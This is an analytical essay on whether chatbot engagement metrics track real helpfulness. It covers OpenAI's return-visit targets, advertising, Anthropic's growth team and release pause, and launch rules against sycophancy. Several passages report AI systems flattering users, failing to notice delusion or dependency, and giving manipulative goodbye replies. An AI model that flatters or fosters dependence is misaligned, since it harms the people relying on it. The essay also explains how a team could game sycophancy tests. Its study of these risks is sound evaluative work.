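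But the people who used the chatbot longest didn't have the worst results. Among people who spent similar amounts of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. Some of this advantage disappeared at high levels of use, particularly with the neutral voice. This is evidence against the idea that whatever makes a chatbot more engaging also makes it more harmful.

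Even this comparison isn't fully randomized, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it. Someone who chats for ten minutes with the less engaging text version may need company more than someone who chats just as long with an expressive voice. Matching people by time could then make text look worse than it is.

The companion survey of more than 4,000 users found only small differences between heavy and ordinary users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups didn't. The survey was voluntary and appeared on the website, although the voice feature started on phones, so it may have missed some of the most attached users.

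Phang and colleagues also followed heavy voice users for up to three months. For most of them, the share of conversations with emotional content stayed about the same or fell, but for a small group it rose. About a tenth of these heavy users accounted for much of the emotional use. The records can't show why some people's use became more emotional, but they suggest that a company should look for harm among those people rather than in the average.

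According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the study led OpenAI's safety researchers to suggest reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion lapsed for months. They were right that the study hadn't shown that heavy use caused loneliness. But OpenAI could have tested that by showing the reminders to a randomly chosen group of users. If that group had then used ChatGPT less and become less lonely than other users, heavy use would have been a likely cause.

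## When is usage a fair measure of a mission?

OpenAI eventually added the break reminders, announcing them on August 4, 2025, in the same statement that played down time spent but treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. The company said time and clicks mattered less than "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that people who get real help from ChatGPT will want more of it and subscribe.

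Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that what people freely choose is evidence of what they value. It is the best defense of engagement metrics, and much of it is right.

### The case for counting use

A service can't help people who don't use it. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) describe how one of them joined Netflix when it still sent out DVDs, ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later.

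Their model gives every option two scores. Enrichment is what the person really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest weighted average:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here are some invented scores for a person whose λ is 0.4, meaning that temptation counts for somewhat more than enrichment.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
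|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Good drama | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling on a phone | 2 | 7 | 5.0 |
| Studying for an exam | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

If a viewer would otherwise be scrolling on their phone, recommending only the documentary leaves them scrolling, which is worth 2 to them, while recommending the drama gives them 6. But if a student would otherwise be studying, which is worth 10, the drama draws them away from it, while the documentary does no harm because they ignore it. Whether it is good to win someone's time depends on what they would otherwise have done, which a service's own logs don't record. Anwar and colleagues tested their recommender on simulations and a set of film ratings, but not on a live service.

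Usage also reflects knowledge that only the user has. Someone who asked a chatbot for help last week knows what they wanted, whether the answer worked and what else they could have done with the time. If they come back, they are acting on that knowledge.

Coming back after a long gap may be better evidence that a product is useful than coming back the next day. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each visit makes another more likely through impulse, which fades quickly, and through usefulness, which fades slowly. If the pull of impulse halved every day and the pull of usefulness halved every 30 days, less than 0.01% of the first would remain after two weeks, compared with 72% of the second. If people behave roughly this way, monthly returns are a better sign of usefulness than daily ones, and OpenAI's October 2025 goal of more daily users relied on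 the weaker sign. But this conclusion depends on impulse fading faster than usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at Meta, left long-term addiction out of their model and tested the model only on artificial data.

Usage can also show when experts are wrong about what will help people. A major short-video platform wanted its users to get more sleep, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it promoted clips of celebrities urging them to rest. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that when the platform tested the campaign on randomly chosen users, their late-night use rose by 14.75%, and they went on using the platform more for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the clips led the recommendation system to raise its estimate of how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it showed them more. If the platform had counted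 only how many people saw a reminder, the campaign would have looked like a success. The usage figures were decisive because the campaign's goal was itself about usage, but they would be less help in judging a campaign to improve people's diets.

### Why longer visits can be worse

Revealed preference assumes that a person has one consistent set of preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan drop that assumption. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl.

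The user in their model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and sees one item at a time. The platform wants to make the user happy but can observe only how long each visit lasts. The result depends on four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.
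- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.

The expected benefit of a visit and its expected length in items are:

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the user wants. The second covers the items they see after they have had enough, each of which reduces their benefit by W. The user's reflective side decides whether to visit, and the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

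With v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1, a visit lasts 2 items and is worth 4 if nothing hooks the user. If the platform makes its content harder to stop watching and changes nothing else, the visit lasts 5 items and is worth 1 at p = 0.75. At p = 0.8, it lasts 6 items and is worth nothing, and if p rises any further, the user quits. A manager who watched only the length of visits would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when p is the only thing that changes, the design with the longest visits leaves the user no better off than staying away.

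The platform could instead make its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.8 with nothing to hook the user. The logs would again show a visit of 5 items, but it would be worth 10 instead of 1.

In this model, maximizing engagement can fail users in only two ways. The content may be harder to stop watching, or it may keep them interested for longer while giving them less value per item, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could explain. If no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it has about the same value, the most engaging design is close to the best one. For example, if p never exceeds 0.1 and v stays within 0.1 of 3, a user whose best possible visit lasts 5 items loses at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10.

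### Time, return visits and second thoughts

The model partly supports OpenAI's position. If a user's reflective side decides whether to visit, return visits are better evidence of value than time spent. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that longer visits by fewer people suggest that a platform is hooking its users. But return visits are good evidence only if people do decide on reflection to come back.

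In this example, a chatbot has three equal groups of users. The time they spend on each item would be worth 1, 2 and 4, respectively, if they spent it on something else. As before, v is 3 and q is 0.5. Design A lets people leave when they have had enough (p = 0). Design B ends each answer with a tempting suggestion (p = 0.6). The last column shows design B with alerts that bring back three quarters of the people who would otherwise stay away.

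| | Design A | Design B | Design B with alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per visit | 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| People who return | 67% | 33% | 83% |
| Average benefit per person, on reflection | 2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

B ranks above A on time spent but below it on return visits, and the return-visit ranking matches what users would say on reflection. With alerts, B ranks higher on both measures, although its users would on average be better off if the chatbot didn't exist. Habit or emotional dependence could bring people back in the same way without alerts.

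### What the field experiments found

On real platforms, what people engage with does differ from what they say they want, but not always by much. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also made them angrier.

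In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. Judging by users' own reports, engagement was a tolerable guide to most tweets but a poor guide to political ones. A single usage figure for the whole site would hide that difference.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of tweets people said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The amount of hostility toward the reader's political opponents hardly changed. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real service might do better. Still, an organization that wants citizens to understand one another can't just choose posts by what people say they want instead of what they click.

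Later work also finds a gap between stated preferences and engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and the resulting rankings were uncorrelated with those of their engagement-based feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. The study concluded that stated preferences could complement engagement data. But people may choose more high-mindedly for an imagined reader than for themselves when tired, so the second study is weak evidence about which feed they would keep using.

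Over a long enough period, a company's usage figures sometimes come to match its users' interests. That happened when YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos and when Facebook removed some of its quality filters. Cunningham and colleagues give an earlier example from 2012, when YouTube began maximizing watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. In another experiment, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users first put more effort into rewording their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

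Such reversals appear to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most were not very worried about reversals and thought the published record exaggerated them because they make interesting reading. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality, the area that matters most to a broadcaster or an educational charity. The experts also acknowledged that systematic public evidence is scarce.

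The Netflix result shows that two weeks of usage data can usually predict two months of viewing, but not that the viewers were better off.

Evidence on intrusive design is mixed too. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram had begun choosing notifications by whether they would change what a person did, rather than by whether the person would click. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes another live test, in which raising the limit on notifications slightly increased daily users but lowered the share of notifications they opened. Pinterest tested badges, the small counters on an app's icon, for more than a year, and the gain in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. A company that waits for a nagging feature to reduce usage before removing it may therefore never remove it.

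These tests come from social media, search and video. Sigerson and colleagues say that changes to a chatbot's model or standing instructions may have a similar problem.

### A coding assistant and an emotional support chatbot

Usage is a fair guide to value when people can easily leave, can judge what they are getting, aren't returning out of habit or dependence, and aren't causing serious harm to anyone else. A coding assistant meets these conditions fairly well, but a chatbot that people use for emotional support often doesn't.

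A programmer who pays for a coding assistant can usually switch to a rival within a day, so continued use is good evidence that the assistant helps. Continued use is weaker evidence when an employer chooses the assistant or requires staff to use it, because usage then reflects the employer's decision.

Someone in distress can close a chatbot just as quickly, but may have nobody else to talk to. A return visit shows only that the chatbot was better than the alternative. For a very lonely person, the value of that alternative, W, may be close to zero, so even a mediocre chatbot will bring them back. If the chatbot also replaces friends, W falls further. Each visit then looks more worthwhile under the formula for benefit, and the person returns more readily as the rest of their life gets worse. Kleinberg and colleagues treat W as fixed, so this extends their model, and nobody has shown how often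 it happens.

Programmers can also judge much of what an assistant gives them. They can see whether the code runs, and tests catch many mistakes within minutes. But security flaws and designs that are hard to change may take months to come to light, so usage is better evidence that an assistant saves time now than that it produces good software. A person who asks a chatbot about a family quarrel knows at once whether the answer was comforting, but has no comparable test of whether it was right. In the sycophancy experiments, people gave higher ratings to the version that took their side.

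Habit can make usage misleading even for a service that people are free to leave. In an experiment described in LSE Business Review (2020), people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became slightly happier and less anxious, and afterward planned to use Facebook much less. Their earlier usage had apparently overstated what the service was worth to them. Coding assistants could create dependence too, since a programmer who stops practicing may lose the ability to work without one. Usage would then stay high partly because of the lost skill.

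The risk is greater with emotional support, because attachment to the chatbot can be the reason for the visit. In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. The statement also treated daily return as a sign of usefulness, but a person who is becoming dependent on ChatGPT will also return daily. OpenAI proposed asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a better test for these conversations, but unlike the return rate, it doesn't produce a daily figure.

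Even a user's best judgment leaves out the effects on other people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election, using five rankings meant to promote more constructive or informative posts. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X, while people reported somewhat worse experiences. The effects were tiny, and the experiment covered only desktop computers. But a company that went by its users' satisfaction would have rejected the change, even though less hostility also benefits people who never use these sites.

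With a coding assistant, the other people affected are mostly those who rely on the finished software. If a flaw exposes a customer's medical records, that customer had no say in which assistant the programmer kept using. With emotional support, the other people affected are the partners, relatives and friends the users talk about. People in the sycophancy experiments were less willing to apologize after talking to an approving chatbot, and a return rate doesn't measure how that affects the person waiting for the apology.

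## Does doing without advertising remove the pressure?

An organization can begin to guide its work by engagement metrics even if it sells no advertising. OpenAI released its flattering update in April 2025 and set its target for daily users that October, before its first test of ads in ChatGPT began on February 9, 2026. Audience figures also influenced schedules at the BBC, which is funded by a licence fee, and at American public stations that depended on donations and grants.

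The ChatGPT case doesn't fully separate the pressure toward engagement from advertising, because OpenAI was already working on ads by December 2025 and may have wanted a large audience ready for them. Ads could also add to a pressure that exists without them. How much they add depends on what behavior other pricing models reward.

### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose a chatbot costs its owner 5 cents a session to run. Ads bring in 8 cents a session, a subscription costs a flat $20 a month, and pay-per-use customers pay 15 cents a session. These figures are invented.

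| Source of revenue | Monthly profit from 20 sessions | Monthly profit from 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.60 | $6 |
| Flat subscription | $19 | $10 |
| Payment by use | $2 | $20 |

With ads, profit rises with every session, whether or not the session helps the user. If a vague answer makes someone come back and ask again, the company gets two chances to show an ad instead of one.

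Payment by use also rewards more use. A programming assistant that takes three attempts at a job earns its seller three times as much as one that gets it right the first time. But the customer pays for the extra attempts and so has a reason to look for a cheaper assistant, while the user of a free chatbot loses only time. Anthropic's stock market filing suggests that sellers don't always stretch the work out. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers' cost per task fell by 40% between two versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Customers would have to buy two thirds more tasks to bring Anthropic the same revenue. Such a cut makes sense for a company that faces competition or expects lower costs to attract much more work.

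A company that charges a flat subscription can still benefit from heavy use, because it needs people to renew. A heavy user earns it $9 a month less than a light one, the reverse of what happens with advertising, but may stay subscribed for longer. Suppose 80% of light users renew each month, compared with 95% of heavy users. The average subscription then lasts 1 / (1 − 0.80), or 5 months, for a light user and 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20 months, for a heavy one. In total, the light user earns the company $95 and the heavy user $200. Someone who visits briefly once a day would be worth even more. Thirty sessions a month cost the company $1.50, and if the daily habit is enough to keep renewal at 95%, that user earns it $370.

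A subscription company can therefore drop time spent as a goal and still want people back every day. OpenAI took a similar position in August 2025, when it rejected time spent as a measure of success but kept tracking return visits. The calculation assumes, however, that visiting more often makes people renew. If people visit and renew because they find the chatbot useful, reminding everyone else to visit won't earn the company much.

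### Anthropic's case against ads

Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. In February 2026, its *Claude is a space to think* announced that Claude would carry no ads, sponsored links or paid product placements. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

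Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to lengthen conversations and bring people back more often. It says these goals aren't "necessarily aligned with being genuinely helpful", because the most useful conversation may be short and need no follow-up. It also expects that advertising, once introduced, would become part of its revenue targets and product decisions.

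This conflicts with the position on return visits in OpenAI's August 2025 statement. But the argument also applies to Anthropic, which sells subscriptions. Subscriptions reward return visits through renewals, and Anthropic's statement doesn't discuss this incentive.

Anthropic also left itself room to introduce ads later. It promises only to be "transparent about our reasons for doing so" if it needs to revisit the policy. OpenAI's history is a reason to take that possibility seriously. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) notes that in 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling". By January 2026, with internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss for the year, OpenAI had announced its first ads.

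Going without ads has probably cost Anthropic little so far. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* considers Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform", so Anthropic has a much smaller audience to sell to advertisers than OpenAI does. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Even an ad business as large as ChatGPT's, which reached $1 billion a year in August 2026, would have added only about 3% to that revenue.

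The promise would be harder to keep if business customers left while large bills were falling due. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power.

### ChatGPT's ads and people who can't pay

OpenAI published its own promises on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The company said that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would always offer a paid version without ads. It added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The ads were for adults on the free version and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

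OpenAI justifies advertising mainly by saying that it gives more people access. A student who can't afford a subscription is better off with a good free chatbot that shows ads than with no chatbot, and somebody has to pay to run it. Altman made this argument in February after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials. In a post quoted by AIChief, he accused Anthropic of serving "rich people" and wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. Anthropic also has a free version, and it says it widens access through discounts for nonprofits and training for teachers in more than 60 countries. But if Altman's comparison is right, ChatGPT reaches far more people who don't pay.

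Ads did not produce that reach, however. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users within weeks of the first ad test, so other money had funded nearly all of that growth. Ads could still help keep the free version running. At the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launching ads, OpenAI announced that they were bringing in an annualized $1 billion. That is under $1 a year for each of ChatGPT's more than 1 billion weekly users, although the average includes subscribers and others who see no ads. A free user who moves to Go pays $96 a year, as much as ads bring in from about a hundred average users. For now, OpenAI has more to gain from persuading people to subscribe than from showing them another ad.

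The same $1 billion is about 2% of the $45 billion that OpenAI reportedly expected to burn in 2026. To pay for much free access, advertising would have to grow many times over, and the reward for winning extra sessions would grow with it. People who can't pay do have some choice, because free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

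OpenAI may find it easy to keep the literal terms of its pledge on time spent, although a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge "looks harder to maintain" than the company's other promises. Most ad campaigns in ChatGPT now use bidding based on clicks or on results such as purchases, so extra minutes alone earn nothing. OpenAI earns more when people come back often and talk about things they might buy, which the pledge doesn't cover.

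This way of charging also complicates the fear that ads will make chatbots foster emotional dependence. During the test, OpenAI kept ads out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. If its software recognized a lonely person's chat as one of these, the chat earned nothing directly. A subscription gives a company more reason to value a lonely person's attachment, because it may lead them to renew. But OpenAI also uses past chats to choose ads, and someone who comes every night for company may also ask about things to buy, in chats where ads can appear.

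Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", and in August it said its measures of trust had remained strong, but it gave no figures either time. NYU Stern points out that users can't tell whether training has biased an answer toward a product. That criticism was published before the first ads appeared, so it describes a risk and isn't evidence that OpenAI has done this.

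### What Anthropic's growth team works toward

Anyone can check Anthropic's promise to avoid ads by opening Claude, but its reason for the promise, that Claude should be helpful even if people then use it less, is much harder to check. The company points to Claude's constitution, a document that describes the character it wants Claude to have and guides its training. The constitution makes being genuinely helpful a core principle. Anthropic has also published results from tests of Claude's sycophancy and of how it handles conversations about suicide. This evidence is about Claude's behavior and doesn't show which metrics Anthropic uses to decide whether to release a new feature.

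The fullest public account of that side of the company comes from Rachitsky's (2026) interview with its head of growth, Amol Avasare, *Anthropic's $1B to $19B growth run*. Avasare's team of about 40 tries to attract more people, guide newcomers to the right product and turn free users into paying ones. He calls a newcomer's first day or so with a product one of the best opportunities to increase long-term retention. The team had also begun using Claude to propose, build and analyze small growth experiments, mostly minor changes to wording and the screen, though a person still approved them. Avasare said that this "prints money" and thought Claude succeeded about as often as a junior product manager.

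Anthropic's growth team cares about retention, although two months earlier the company had said that how often people return need not match how helpful the product is. These positions can be reconciled, since a newcomer who discovers that Claude can build a financial model may return because Claude is useful. But OpenAI defends counting return visits in the same way, and neither company has shown how many of its return visits happen because people find the product useful.

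Avasare also said he won't allow an experiment that crosses a red line, such as one on AI safety, whatever it might earn. He will allow some experiments that he merely dislikes, but the more he dislikes one, the larger the gain he wants to see. Under these rules, a clingy notification that nobody classes as a safety matter might be allowed if it earned enough.

Avasare said his team is comfortable "leaving money on the table" to protect safety, the brand and users' experience. He gave an example from Mercury, a banking company where he used to work. His team there spent three months improving the quality of the sign-up process while ignoring its metrics, and the share of people who finished signing up rose significantly. This supports his view that quality brings growth. But a better sign-up process helps both the customer and the company, so the example can't show what a team does when their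 interests conflict. Avasare was also inviting listeners to apply for jobs, which gave him a reason to present his current team well.

Revenue is the clearest working metric in his account. He recalled that when Anthropic drew up a base plan and an aggressive plan for 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pushed for the aggressive one and thought the company could go much higher. It is not publicly known whether product teams also have targets for daily users or return rates. Outsiders know about OpenAI's 5% target only because employees disclosed it, so the lack of a similar leak from Anthropic doesn't establish whether it has such a target.

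### Holding back new models

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This meant giving up something more valuable than a growth experiment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees from teams that build models to safety and security work.

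New models attract customers, so holding one back risks losing customers to rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In an early example given by Avasare, Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but decided not to release it, for fear of starting a race. The November decision also went further than Mowshowitz had expected. A month earlier, he had concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

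Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper limit on the revenue lost to the training delay. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. Suppose growth continued at that rate, all of it came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late. Revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower than without the delay (1 − 1.45^(−6/13)).

The real cost is probably much smaller, because customers keep finding new uses for the models they already have. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay left those models on sale. Anthropic could also afford to wait. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that it had just raised $81 billion in its stock market debut. Its shares rose about 7% after the announcement, so investors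 evidently didn't expect a heavy loss, though rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

Anthropic is also doing less on its own than it wants all companies to do. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one, but for now Anthropic will try waiting 14 days.

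The pause is good evidence that Anthropic will delay some usage when it thinks a model is too risky to release, but weak evidence about engagement metrics. A company can hold back a dangerous model and still judge the ones on sale by how often people return. OpenAI's withdrawal of the April 2025 update and its retirement of GPT-4o are closer tests, because each removed a model that some users were coming back for. A comparable test for Anthropic would be a version of Claude that increased return visits in an A/B test but careful reviewers thought served people worse.

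### Trusts, foundations and product targets

Both companies have legal structures meant to protect their missions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

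Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's public-benefit status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation". But OpenAI's operating company, which the foundation controls, is also a public benefit corporation, so the legal duty doesn't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI.

The duty is also too general to determine what a product team should measure. A board could weigh everyone's interests in good faith and still approve a target for daily users, reasoning that wider use spreads the benefits of AI. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI throughout 2025, but this did not prevent the April launch or the October target. The companion app Flourish is a more encouraging case. A public benefit corporation owns it, and De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative replies when users said goodbye. Its legal form may not be the reason, since people who set out to build a wellness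 app might have avoided such replies anyway.

These structures affect who can overrule a commercial decision. Directors with a public-benefit duty can legally accept lower profits, and a trust that elects most of a board can choose directors who would do so. But directors can't object to a usage target they don't know about. If Helen Toner's testimony is right, OpenAI's management didn't tell the board before it launched ChatGPT. A board could much more easily miss one product team's target for how often users return.

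## Which safeguards against engagement metrics have worked?

A safeguard against engagement metrics works if it leads an organization to make a different decision. A review meeting achieves little if every launch goes ahead as before. Outsiders who apply this standard will somewhat underrate good safeguards, because they hear about the products that launch and rarely about the ones a reviewer stopped.

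Robert Silvey separated research from decisions at the BBC, which helped keep audience figures advisory until overnight ratings arrived. A chatbot company would find that separation harder to maintain because it runs A/B tests to decide what to launch. It can still assign the tests to people who gain nothing from the results.

A quality measure gives managers something to weigh against usage. The BBC's Appreciation Index influenced which radio comedies the BBC commissioned, but the BBC had no ratings for single radio episodes to weigh against it. An organization that measures both quality and usage needs a written rule for cases where the two measures conflict, and the ZDF-Compass has none.

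### One launch under three rules

In a hypothetical case, a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who return each week from 50% to 51%. Its sycophancy score, the share of test conversations in which it flatters the user or gives in to a false claim, also rises, from 4% to 7%.

A company could combine the two changes into one score:

score = percentage gain in return − w × rise in sycophancy, in points

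Here w is the weight the company gives to sycophancy. It launches if the score is above zero.

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate only | +2 | Launch |
| Weighted score, w = 0.5 | 2 − 0.5 × 3 = +0.5 | Launch |
| Weighted score, w = 1 | 2 − 1 × 3 = −1 | Reject |
| Fixed limit of 5% on sycophancy | 7% is over the limit | Reject |

A team that answers only for the return rate can raise it with alerts or cliffhangers, and the sycophancy score never enters the discussion.

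The weighted score depends on w, which the data can't determine. The verdict changes when w passes two thirds, so a manager who wants to launch can look at the results and then argue for 0.5. Fixing the weight in advance prevents this, but the team can still offset the flattery with more usage. If w is 1 and new alerts raise return by another 1.5%, the score becomes 3.5 − 3, or +0.5, and the company launches the same flattering chatbot with alerts added.

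Under a fixed limit, higher usage can't make up for too much flattery, so the team has more reason to manipulate the test. Suppose the limit is 5% of test conversations and a version flatters users in 7%. If the team replaces half the conversations with arithmetic questions that give no opening for flattery, the measured rate falls to 3.5% and the version passes. The team can also try several versions and rely on luck. A version with a true rate of 7% would pass a test of 100 conversations about 29% of the time, and at least one of three such versions would pass about 64% of the time.

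The company can make this harder by having someone outside the team choose the conversations, keep them secret and count the attempts. It also needs a bigger test, because reliably telling 4% from 7% takes about 680 conversations for each version, by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. The limit should apply to the level of sycophancy, because a 2-point limit on each increase would let the chatbot go from 4% to 5.5% and then to 7% in two launches.

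A fixed limit suits harms that extra usage can't make up for. It is crude, though, because it would also reject a version that flattered people slightly more but gave far better medical information.

### OpenAI's promise to block launches

After withdrawing the flattering update in 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, as reasons it might block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to staff who try out new versions by hand, and publish known limitations with each update.

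These promises addressed what had gone wrong that April, when uneasy testers had to argue against favorable numbers. But OpenAI didn't name anyone who could refuse a launch, or set a score that would block one. That makes it hard to show that OpenAI has broken the promises, and equally hard for a tester to invoke them.

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations with people who may be experiencing delusions or mania, and made them part of the safety review before each launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update that month, prepared with more than 170 mental health experts, led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

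System cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, show what happened when later versions scored worse on these tests. The figures below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *GPT-5.6* (2026), are the share of responses that complied with OpenAI's policies. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so failures are much rarer in ordinary use. The method changed between the two launches, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

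| Launch | Test | Previous version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

In November, the failure rate for emotional reliance roughly quadrupled, from 1.4% to 5.5%. OpenAI called this a slight regression and noted that the new model was still far better than the August 2025 version, which had scored 68.8%. OpenAI's early measurements from live A/B tests showed a small improvement on mental health, which gave it some reason to discount the lower test score there. The live measurements for emotional reliance also pointed to a decline, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI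 launched the model and said it was investigating.

The launch came within weeks of the Code Orange message, and OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor. The timing fits an attempt to win users back after complaints that GPT-5 was cold. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that the usage target influenced this decision.

In August 2026, failures on the self-harm test tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, the only one of the three declines that OpenAI found statistically significant. OpenAI launched the new model after live experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The new model also made roughly 60% fewer factual errors, answered health questions better, and still scored higher on the self-harm test than the May version, which scored 85.2%.

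But live experiments can easily miss a rare harm. OpenAI had acknowledged in November that its live measurements had wide error bars because bad responses were so rare and the A/B tests relatively small. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the company's estimate that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. By the rule of thumb, detecting a 10% relative rise in that share takes about 1.1 million people per version.

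In both cases, OpenAI launched even though one kind of test had shown a problem. This was not exactly the mistake of April 2025, because the live tests that reassured the company this time measured harmful responses as well as whether users liked the model. OpenAI has done more to keep its promise to measure these problems than its promise to let them block a launch. None of these documents describes a behavior test blocking a ChatGPT launch, but a version that failed in testing would probably never get a system card.

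There is less evidence on sycophancy. The contents page of the August 2026 card lists tests for mental health, hallucinations and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may run one without publishing the results.

TechRound's *ChatGPT Has Been Flattering You and It Could Be Costing Your Business* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI released an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as answers containing "You'll never believe…". The update is evidence that OpenAI will cut back on phrasing that could keep people talking. But the phrasing had already reached users, so OpenAI had either missed it in the review before launch or let it through.

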